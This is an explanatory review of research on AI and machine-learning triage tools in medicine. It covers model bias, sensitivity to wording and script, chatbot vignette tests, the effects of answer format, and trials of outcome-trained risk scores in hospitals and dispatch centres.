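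A detail that only made the model less consistent would still cause some harmful switches. Suppose a model picks the right patient in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and a new detail makes it switch at random in 5% of them. It would lose 35 correct answers and gain 15, so counting only the losses would exaggerate the damage. But random switching should be about as common when the added detail is race or insurance as when it is frequent visits. The differences between details are therefore better evidence of a specific effect than the 9.4% alone.

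The team also compared neutral and stigmatising descriptions. According to Alexander, the stigmatising version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some pairs differed in their facts as well as their wording, although Alexander calls the two versions different ways of phrasing the same idea. For example, one neutral entry was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy", while its stigmatising counterpart described a patient who was injecting heroin and had last used it that day.

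The two descriptions differ in their facts as well as their wording, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The extra facts don't justify the lower priority either, because injecting heroin that day brings a risk of overdose and serious infection, which should make a triage nurse more concerned. A fairer test would describe the same drug use in neutral and judgemental terms.

Jarrett stresses that bias varies by model, and the contrast with Aljohani and colleagues' results supports this. Language had a large effect on the original Qwen model but caused no consistent harm in the three models Jarrett tested.

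### The same language in another script

Many people in India type Hindi or Telugu in the Roman alphabet, spelling the words roughly as they sound. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, tested how this affects triage, using 3,153 WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian maternal health organisation in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. More than four-fifths of the Hindi messages were in Roman script. Models had to label each message "emergency", "non-emergency" or "insufficient information". The table averages the results for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-80B.

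| True category and model's label | Native script | Roman script |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, labelled emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency, labelled insufficient information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Emergency, labelled non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Non-emergency, labelled non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency, labelled insufficient information | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Non-emergency, labelled emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |

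The models caught almost as many emergencies in Roman script as in native script. When an emergency message was romanised, they were less likely to call it a non-emergency and more likely to say that they needed more information. Asking for more information is the safer mistake if the service sends the mother a question straight away, but she still waits if it leaves her message for someone to read the next day.

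Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly two million extra errors among the organisation's 41 million users, counting every wrong label equally. Many of these errors would be like one of their examples, in which GPT-4o described a romanised Hindi message as a general question about the eighth month of pregnancy but labelled it as having insufficient information. It labelled a similar question in Marathi script as a non-emergency.

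This example suggests that a model can understand a message and still triage it differently. To measure how often that happened, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read Qwen3-32B's reasoning and judge whether it had understood each message it triaged wrongly. Among the real romanised messages, GPT-5.1 judged that Qwen3-32B had understood 73% of those in Hindi but fewer than half in each of the other languages: 47% in Punjabi, 39% in Marathi, 34% in Nepali, 26% in Telugu and 19% in Kannada.

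The real messages in the two scripts came from different people with different problems, so the researchers also had GPT-4o translate 453 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical test questions, into both scripts of each language. They kept the pairs in which the model seemed to have understood both versions. Triage was still worse in Roman script, scoring 70.9 out of 100, compared with 74.8, on a measure that balances missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4o's spelling may be more regular than that of people typing on their phones.

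Converting every romanised message to native script before triage and instructing GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the share of emergencies it caught from 64% to 52%. Using the same procedure only for messages that the model had first labelled as having insufficient information raised the share to 69%. Under that rule the share can't fall, because messages already labelled as emergencies keep their label. The overall score also rose, so the gain did not come simply from labelling more messages as emergencies.

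### Typing errors, hedging and exclamations

People who write in the expected script still express themselves differently. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered 61 questions from a set of cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, then asked GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med whether each patient should manage at home.

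| Change to the message | Advice about managing at home changed | Increase in advice for less care |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive words such as "wow" and "really" | 12.9% | 6.5 points |
| Hedging such as "maybe" and "kind of" | 9.8% | 3.0 points |
| Typing errors | 7.0% | 1.0 point |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8% | 3.5 points |
| Extra spaces | 6.4% | 3.6 points |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7–9% increase in advice to manage at home. In the study's table, figures of that size show how often advice changed. The shift towards less care was smaller, and for typing errors it could be due to chance.

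Extra spaces can't change the meaning of a message, so they are the clearest evidence that form alone affects these models. Hedging is harder to interpret because it can change the meaning. "I think I may have had a fever" is weaker evidence of a fever than "I had a fever", and a doctor might reasonably respond to it differently, ideally by asking whether the patient had taken their temperature. Words like "really" and "very" can also change the meaning, but they should make a symptom sound worse, and the models recommended less care when messages were expressive.

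Such differences may affect people less than models. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave similar messages to 36 medical students and four models of the same generation. Changes in the patient's sex and the writing style affected the models' answers more than the students'. However, no student saw two versions of the same message, so the study can't show whether any one student would have answered differently. The models were much more cautious than the students and hardly ever recommended that patients manage at home.

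GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now old. Wong tested much newer models but varied only age and sex, so that experiment doesn't show whether newer models still react to spaces or hedging. The script study is more recent evidence that unusual spelling can cause problems, but newer versions of its models now exist too.

### Relying on the first complaint

Researchers usually give a model a patient's complete message or record. In a real triage conversation, the nurse learns the facts one at a time, usually starting with the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for coming. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the facts that come later. They turned 425 emergency records from Boston into simulated nurse-patient conversations, and two clinicians wrote another 50.

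In one experiment, models read a conversation in stages and at each stage could either choose an ESI level or wait to read more. Three expert clinicians did the same. The score is a weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement with the correct levels and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Larger errors count more heavily, so confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as being off by one level.

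| | Complete record (425 cases) | Conversation in stages (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Clinicians | – | 0.89–0.94 |

The clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained enough information to choose the right triage level. The clinicians waited longer than the models before deciding, but deciding early can't fully explain the models' poor scores. When Srirag and colleagues made the models choose a level at every stage, reading more of the conversation brought no clear improvement. Turning on the models' step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem either.

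When the researchers then removed the opening exchange about the chief complaint from the conversations, the models' scores changed at every later stage. Removing later parts made almost no difference. The models could list the warning signs in those later parts when asked, but didn't use them well when choosing a triage level.

Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to stick to a first impression. But when they moved the chief complaint to the end of the conversation, the models' final scores returned to normal. This suggests the models rely heavily on the complaint wherever it appears, not just on whatever comes first.

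This habit is dangerous when the decisive fact comes later, as the vital signs did for the 57-year-old with a cough. All six models that Srirag and colleagues tested also undertriaged level 1 patients at every stage.

Human call handlers face a similar risk when callers open with a misleading symptom, like the Copenhagen woman who compared her abdominal pain to kidney stones. Many call handlers make mistakes because they never ask the decisive question. When a model is given a complete conversation, the answer is already in the text, so its mistakes are more like that of the Dutch call handler who heard about the bruises and misjudged them.

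Srirag and colleagues did not plant misleading complaints, so their results can't show whether models would handle these callers better or worse than people do. Taking a majority vote among several models would probably not help much, because the models agreed with each other more than with the correct triage levels.

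## Testing health chatbots with written cases

Researchers have tested consumer health chatbots mainly with vignettes, short written cases for which doctors have already agreed the correct triage level.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT Health that began two days after OpenAI launched it. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. They entered each of the 60 resulting cases 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a relative or friend played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. In each of its 960 responses, the chatbot had to write a short explanation and choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the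 emergency department now.

Three physicians on the research team set the reference standard using guidelines from 56 medical societies. They chose a single correct level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest. The table covers the vignettes with a single correct level.

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
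| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reports that the chatbot wrongly told 64.8% of people with minor problems to seek immediate care, but that figure also includes advice to see a doctor in the next few weeks. One of the four home-care scenarios was a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, and 31 of the 32 responses to it counted as overtriage. Many doctors would probably not object to an appointment for that patient.

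### The two emergencies behind the 52%

All 64 emergency responses came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin). After a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies.

| Undertriaged responses | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
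|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six emergencies, the undertriage rate is 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of how often the chatbot misses real emergencies, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers included. The test was also smaller than its 960 responses make it look, since, as one referee pointed out, they are not 960 separate tests if most of the variations make no difference.

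Race, sex and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out large effects. For Black patients, the confidence interval for the odds of undertriage ran from about 0.5 to 7.5 times the odds for White patients.

Remarks from a relative or friend playing down the symptoms affected the chatbot's advice only in vignettes with two acceptable levels. In those vignettes, the chatbot departed from its usual answer in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. According to the study's abstract, most of these changes were towards less urgent care, but the majority was only 21 of 40, and eight of the 40 changes occurred without any remark. The remarks made the advice less consistent but rarely made it clearly unsafe, since only three of the 480 responses to these vignettes fell below the acceptable range.

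### Suicide alerts

ChatGPT Health can show a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. In one vignette about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none when the researchers added normal test results. They then tested seven such scenarios with and without the test results, and the banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses.

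In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior author Girish Nadkarni calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The totals give little support for this. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had thought of a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when they had not, and 23 of those 25 came from a single scenario. "Erratic" would be a better description, but that is still a serious problem, because five in six responses to patients who had thought of a method lacked the banner.

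The banner is separate from the chatbot's triage advice, which was much better for psychiatric cases. Only one of the 64 psychiatric responses with a single correct level was too low.

### Naming the danger but advising a wait

In the asthma scenario, a 36-year-old has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The version with test results includes low oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which can mean the patient is tiring and no longer breathing well enough. One response described the carbon dioxide reading as an early sign of poor ventilation, but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

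One undertriaged response to the diabetes scenario correctly named early or mild ketoacidosis. An evaluator who scored only the diagnosis would have marked it correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot was confusing ketoacidosis with ordinary high blood sugar, which a patient can often manage at home. If so, the chatbot had identified the illness but not how quickly it needs treatment.

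Another possibility is that a model registers the urgency but loses some of that information when it has to choose a level. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues looked for this in three small open models, using the same 60 vignettes, in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026). They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. Using activity recorded while the model processed the patient's description, the classifier ranked an emergency above a non-emergency at least 95% of the time. It did worse on activity from just before the model chose its answer letter.

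This fits the idea that a model can recognise urgency without acting on it, but doesn't prove it. A classifier may extract information that the model doesn't use in its decision, and nobody outside OpenAI can run the same test on ChatGPT Health.

The chatbot's stated confidence did not help identify its errors. It averaged 79% for correct responses and 76% for incorrect ones, and that small difference seems to reflect how hard each vignette was. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), all 23 cases of emergency undertriage came with a high confidence rating.

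### Criticism and retests

OpenAI told Digital Health that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health or how the product is meant to work. It told Pulse Today that it welcomed independent research and continuously updates the model. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI had said at launch that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that people will use it for triage regardless of the disclaimer.

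The prompt told the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. Two of the three referees doubted that the prompts resembled what patients write, and one also objected to making the chatbot choose a letter. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged both limitations but argued that the chatbot was unlikely to do better in real use, because real messages are less complete than their vignettes. That argument is weaker if the answer format itself causes errors or if a follow-up question would have supplied the missing facts.

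Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how the answer format affects newer models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In their own version of the asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

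In an earlier version of their paper, the researchers concluded that natural conversation restores triage performance. They withdrew that general claim after testing six models on the original 60 written cases.

| Message and answer format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, the four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
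| Rewritten in a patient's style, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free answers now looked more dangerous, although every one that counted as undertriage in the patient-style messages advised the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the two language models that scored the answers often chose "within 24–48 hours".

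Seeing a doctor today is much safer than waiting two days, so the 50% overstates the danger. The asthma case without test results is harder to explain away, because even with the original prompt, the six models chose the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs. The physician who reviewed a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think this patient necessarily needed an emergency department, so part of the dispute is between doctors. The team could not access ChatGPT Health in its region, so it can't show that the product would have done better in another format.

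*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a much larger set of cases, including 527 with a single correct triage level, of which 262 were clear emergencies. Every model undertriaged more often when it answered conversationally than when it was forced to choose a level. On average, undertriage rose from 11.5% in forced choices to 23.8% in conversational answers, while overtriage fell from 17.9% to 4.7%. For GPT-5-mini, which Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded as the model behind ChatGPT Health, undertriage rose from 16.5% to 28.6%.

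A language model also scored these conversations, so it may again have counted some same-day advice as not urgent enough. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that chatbots appear to miss emergencies mainly because they are forced to answer with a letter. All 12 models now have successors.

Twenty emergency physicians rated most of the 914 cases in AcuityBench, five physicians to a case. They disagreed too much on 217 cases for those cases to have a clear answer. A benchmark that gives each of those cases a single correct urgency level would count some reasonable advice as an error.

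Not every product seems to err in the same direction. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, tended towards caution.

### Agreement with an existing label

Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Decision Models*, describe newer models that return a choice, a yes or no, or a score instead of written advice, so other software can act on the output directly. These models are fast and cheap enough to run on thousands of cases. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested one called Jev, which processed 925 decision points in under two minutes.

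Physicians can label a few hundred vignettes, but labelling 10,000 hospital cases would take far longer. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compares two triage tools on 40 vignettes based on Boston hospital records and on a separate set of 10,030 cases. Only five of the 40 vignettes were at ESI level 1, so the larger set is much more useful for testing performance on rare emergencies, if its labels are right. One shortcut is to use the output of an existing triage algorithm as the label.

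High agreement with an existing algorithm is weak evidence that a new model is safe. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have an emergency and the old algorithm catches 400 of them. A new model that agrees with it on 95% of patients disagrees on 500. The new model might catch all 500 emergencies, if the disagreements include the 100 that the old algorithm missed, or none, if they include the 400 that it caught. Its sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

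Agreement between the two systems can show that switching would change few decisions, which matters to a hospital that already trusts its algorithm. If earlier research has checked the old algorithm against patients' outcomes, evaluators can concentrate on the cases where the two systems disagree. In this example, doctors could find out which system was right more often by reviewing 500 records instead of 10,000, but they wouldn't find emergencies that both systems missed.

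### Members of the public using chatbots

Even a chatbot that triages every written case correctly helps only if people give it the right facts and follow its advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient, then chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance and listed the conditions they had considered.

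| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care. They were worse at identifying relevant conditions, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

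Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions participants chose were not correct much more often.

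Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Kenny Lin, a family physician, concludes in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that chatbots must get much better at asking questions. This would help with the missing facts, just as it would have helped the Dutch call handlers who never asked about a head injury. But it wouldn't fix the second loss, when users saw the right condition and didn't choose it. A chatbot could reduce that loss by giving one clear instruction, such as "go to the emergency department now", before listing possible causes.

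The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Poor communication was only part of the problem, since the models chose the wrong level of care in 44% of cases even when given the full scenario. The participants were reading scenarios and weren't ill themselves. Real patients can check where it hurts, but they may also be frightened or confused.

### From written cases to real users

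Vignettes are good at showing that a particular failure can happen. Researchers can present the same rare emergency 16 times without putting anyone at risk, and they can run counterfactual tests. ChatGPT Health's advice to wait in a case of ketoacidosis was a real fault in the January 2026 version of the product, even if users rarely encountered it.

Vignettes can't show how often users encounter such a fault. Suppose ChatGPT Health undertriages 87.5% of asthma attacks, as it did in the test, and handles every other emergency correctly. Its overall undertriage rate would be about 4% if asthma attacks make up one in 20 of the emergencies users ask about, and about 44% if they make up half.

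Whoever writes a vignette also selects and organises the facts, which is much of what a real patient has to do. The Copenhagen caller who compared her abdominal pain to kidney stones might have typed little more than that comparison. Using language models to simulate patients doesn't solve this problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated users, 57.3% of the simulated users chose the right level of care, more than the real participants did. A scenario's difficulty for simulated users was only weakly related to its difficulty for people.

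Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's answers so that a chatbot can ask questions before giving advice. This would work much like the simulated callers in the Dutch study and would show whether a chatbot asks the decisive question, but not whether the user goes to hospital.

A test without a control group also can't show whether people would be safer without the chatbot. Someone who gets advice to see a doctor tomorrow might otherwise have called an ambulance or stayed at home for a week. The trial by Bean and colleagues allows that comparison for imagined illnesses, but for real ones researchers would need to know what users asked and what happened to them. The editors of *Nature Medicine* asked Ramaswamy and colleagues to include data on actual use of ChatGPT Health if they could, but none were available.

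## Outcome-trained tools in hospitals and dispatch centres

Hospitals and ambulance services already have outcome data that chatbot researchers lack. They can train a model to predict a later event, such as intensive care admission or death, instead of the triage level a nurse assigned. If a nurse places a patient at level 3 and the patient is in intensive care by evening, training on intensive care admissions keeps the model from learning the nurse's mistake.

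### TriageGO at three emergency departments

TriageGO estimates each patient's risk of three events: critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department, and admission. Its inputs are age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, known medical problems and how the patient arrived. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* that a high enough risk of critical care or surgery leads to a recommendation of level 1 or 2, and that the chance of admission guides the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5. In the version that Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023) studied in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, a 15% risk of either critical care or emergency surgery was enough for level 1. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short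 explanation, and can overrule it.

The lower triage levels depend on whether doctors are likely to admit the patient, which can put a frail man who lives alone ahead of someone who needs care sooner.

Three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system introduced the tool between May 2021 and April 2023. Levin and colleagues compared the 180 days before its introduction at each site with 180 days afterwards. The figures for levels 1 and 2 are the total minus the other levels.

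| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses put almost the same number of patients in the top two levels as before, although visits had risen by 9%. The main change was that many patients who would once have been at level 3 went to level 4 or 5, and so to faster treatment areas. After adjusting for other changes, Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 minutes of the reduction in length of stay to the tool.

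None of this shows whether nurses missed fewer critically ill patients. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question by reporting how nurses' sensitivity and specificity changed after the tool arrived. In a review and meta-analysis, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) used subgroup results, including that study's, to project fewer missed critical illnesses among some racial and ethnic minority groups and among patients with limited English. This implies that sensitivity rose in those groups. If sensitivity rose overall while the share of patients in levels 1 and 2 fell, nurses were sorting patients better rather than just being more cautious.

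Ashour and colleagues nevertheless judged the equity study to be at serious risk of bias because it had no comparison group. Staffing, crowding and the mix of patients could have changed over the same months, which included part of the Covid-19 pandemic. A department with more minor cases would have a smaller share of patients in the top levels even if nurses sorted people as before.

Several of the researchers also have a financial interest in the result. Levin and Hinson work for Danaher Diagnostics and are entitled to royalties from TriageGO. Danaher funded the 2026 study and owns Radiometer, which sells the tool. Three of the seven people who wrote the equity study listed an affiliation with Beckman Coulter, another Danaher company. The 2026 study estimates that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million under one accounting method and $0.9 million under another. Both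 gains come from treating more patients, so a hospital could profit from the tool whether or not its nurses missed fewer emergencies.

### Missing medical histories

TriageGO uses patients' known medical problems as an input, but not their race, and those problems are missing from many records. Teeple and colleagues measured how this missing information affects a model built like TriageGO. For 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital, they compared the model's predictions from the problems on record at triage with its predictions from the fuller list at the end of the visit.

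The fuller list made the model more accurate for both Black and White patients. The gains did not differ by race on one standard measure of accuracy, but on some other measures they were slightly larger for White patients, so missing history seemed to hurt predictions for them a little more.

That is mildly reassuring, but the fuller list also has gaps. At triage, about 36% of patients in each group had no problems listed. By the end of the visit, the share had fallen to 20.4% of White patients and 24.1% of Black patients. If doctors looked less hard for illness in Black patients, the comparison would understate how much those patients' missing history matters. The later list also includes some conditions that began during the visit, which triage nurses could not have known about.

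### The Swedish risk scores

In Uppsala, Sweden, nurses who answer emergency calls give each ambulance response one of four priorities, from 1A to 2B. In *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (2019), Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues trained models on those nurses' records to predict admission to a ward, critical care, and death within two days. They averaged the three predictions with equal weight.

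They averaged the outcomes because each is biased in its own way. Hospitals have their own admission habits, for example, and staff can prevent some kinds of death more easily than others. Averaging should dilute a bias that affects only one outcome, but it can't dilute one that all three share, and all three describe what happens after the patient reaches hospital.

A patient with a severe allergic reaction, for example, needs an ambulance at once but may need little hospital care after the crew has treated them. Spangler and colleagues worked out what would have happened to 13,595 patients in 2018 if the score alone had set their priority, with the same number of patients at each level. The shares below are calculated from their results.

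| Patients in the two lower priorities, as a share of those who | Nurses' priorities | Score's priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Received critical care | 44% | 27% |
| Died within two days | 26% | 15% |
| Went to hospital with lights and sirens | 14% | 37% |

The score would have missed fewer of the patients who became critically ill in hospital, but many more of those whom the ambulance crew rushed there. The result in the last row may be partly circular, since a crew sent out with lights and sirens may be more likely to use them on the way to hospital. Even so, a service that judged the score only by hospital outcomes would not have noticed that it missed more of the patients who were rushed in.

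Admission was an especially poor guide to how nurses judged urgency. Hospitals admitted 52% of the patients in the highest priority and 49% of those in the lowest. The nurses' priorities were not arbitrary, though, since they predicted death within two days to some extent.

The scores also underestimated the risk of death within two days for the oldest quarter of patients, as did the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which hospitals and ambulance crews calculate from vital signs and level of consciousness. NEWS also underestimated how often older people would be admitted, but Spangler and colleagues could not tell whether this was because NEWS was inaccurate or because doctors admit older people too readily.

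### A randomised trial among low-priority callers

For their next study, the Uppsala researchers changed the training targets. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, report the MADLAD trial, which tested a model with four:

- an abnormal finding when the ambulance crew first checks the patient's airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness (weight 4)
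- transport to hospital with lights and sirens (weight 2)
- treatment by the crew, such as oxygen or a drug, or an advance call to the hospital (weight 1)
- admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days (weight 1)

Events before the patient reaches hospital now make up seven-eighths of the weight, so the patient with the allergic reaction should rank much higher.

The trial covered situations in which at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. A nurse had decided that each patient needed an ambulance, but not urgently. The patients' median age was 77, and one of the call types was "general elderly". A dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. In half of the situations, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest risk score. The dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and sent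 the ambulance to whichever patient they thought needed it most.

The primary outcome was whether the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, based on vital signs the crew measured on arrival. Ties counted as correct.

| How the first patient was chosen | Went to the patient with the highest NEWS |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| By staff without the score | 62.5% |
| By staff who saw the score | 68.3% |
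| By the score alone (estimate) | 72.2% |

Across 1,245 situations, the score led to a better choice in about one case in 17. It nearly doubled the margin by which staff beat random choice, from 7 percentage points to 13.

The evidence for this gain is fragile. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63 and a p-value of 0.047. The researchers filled in missing vital signs with a method that involves chance, and they report that a different random seed can move the result to either side of statistical significance. They had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early because the trial had to go into a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers may also have tried again when they saw no score, since 200 of the 350 attempts excluded for breaking the protocol had begun in the control group.

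Using NEWS addresses a problem that affects most evaluations of triage. Scoring both groups only on the model's own training targets would have given the model an unfair advantage over dispatchers with a different idea of who needs an ambulance. Spangler and colleagues present this as a question of AI alignment, because a model can predict its targets well even if they are the wrong targets. NEWS isn't wholly independent of the model, though, because the researchers chose the 4:2:1:1 weights so that the score would behave like NEWS in their older data.

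Staff followed the score in 81% of situations. The screen showed red when the model was confident and orange when it wasn't. Staff followed it equally often in both cases, although the model's choice had the highest NEWS more often in red cases (78.5%) than in orange ones (67.4%).

Once the risk score was accounted for, neither age nor sex helped to predict a patient's NEWS, so the model didn't seem to underrate older people or women by that standard. It favoured patients with breathing difficulty, patients with infection or fever, and those in the "general elderly" category more often than dispatchers did. This is encouraging, since older people with vague complaints are easy to overlook. But a check based on NEWS would miss seriously ill older people whose vital signs are normal. The trial's published results aren't broken down by ethnicity or language.

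In the trial, the score probably helped to send the first ambulance to a sicker patient, but the trial did not test whether patients did better. Every patient in it was due to get an ambulance, so it also can't show what would happen if a service used the score to decide who doesn't get one.

### The cardiac-arrest alert in Copenhagen

An earlier trial in Copenhagen used a much narrower target. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that followed emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. It used patterns in the words spoken, not vocal stress. When the probability passed a threshold, the software alerted the dispatcher, except in the control group. The researchers checked each case against the Danish cardiac arrest registry.

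Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of 318 cardiac arrests with the alert and 90.5% of 336 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The alert did not speed up recognition either.

Across 169,049 calls, 1,110 of them about cardiac arrests, the software itself identified 85.0% of the arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. In the trial, it typically raised the alarm about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest.

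One reason for the disappointing result is the choice of calls. The trial included only arrests that the software had detected, which left out about one in seven. Dispatchers turned out to recognise more than nine in ten of the included arrests on their own. The researchers had designed the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, which would have taken recognition above 100%.

False alarms are another likely reason. More than four in five of the calls that the software flagged were not cardiac arrests. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That may be justified for a condition that kills within minutes, but it helps to explain why a dispatcher might ignore the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues think that more training would have helped and that the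 software needs to raise fewer false alarms. They did not break down the results by patients' age, sex or language.

In the Swedish trial, dispatchers asked for the score when they had to choose between patients, which may be why they used it more. In later work on what callers say, Li and colleagues (2026) found that dispatchers' free-text notes contain useful information about risk in suspected heart and lung emergencies, but they have not yet tested their model elsewhere or on live calls.

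### A good score that changed one treatment plan

The RISKINDEX, a score from Maastricht in the Netherlands, predicts death within 31 days from a patient's age, sex and blood tests. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, the protocol for a trial of the score, says that the test results are available within two hours of arrival, which is too late for the score to be used at triage.

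ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports on 1,303 adults assessed by internal medicine specialists. Doctors saw the score for 644 of them. The researchers compared the score with the doctors' intuition using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing would give 0.5. The score had an AUC of 0.84, while the doctors' answers to three questions about their concern, the severity of the illness and whether a death would surprise them had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.76.

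The score changed the treatment plan for one patient. Admissions, intensive care and length of stay were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each.

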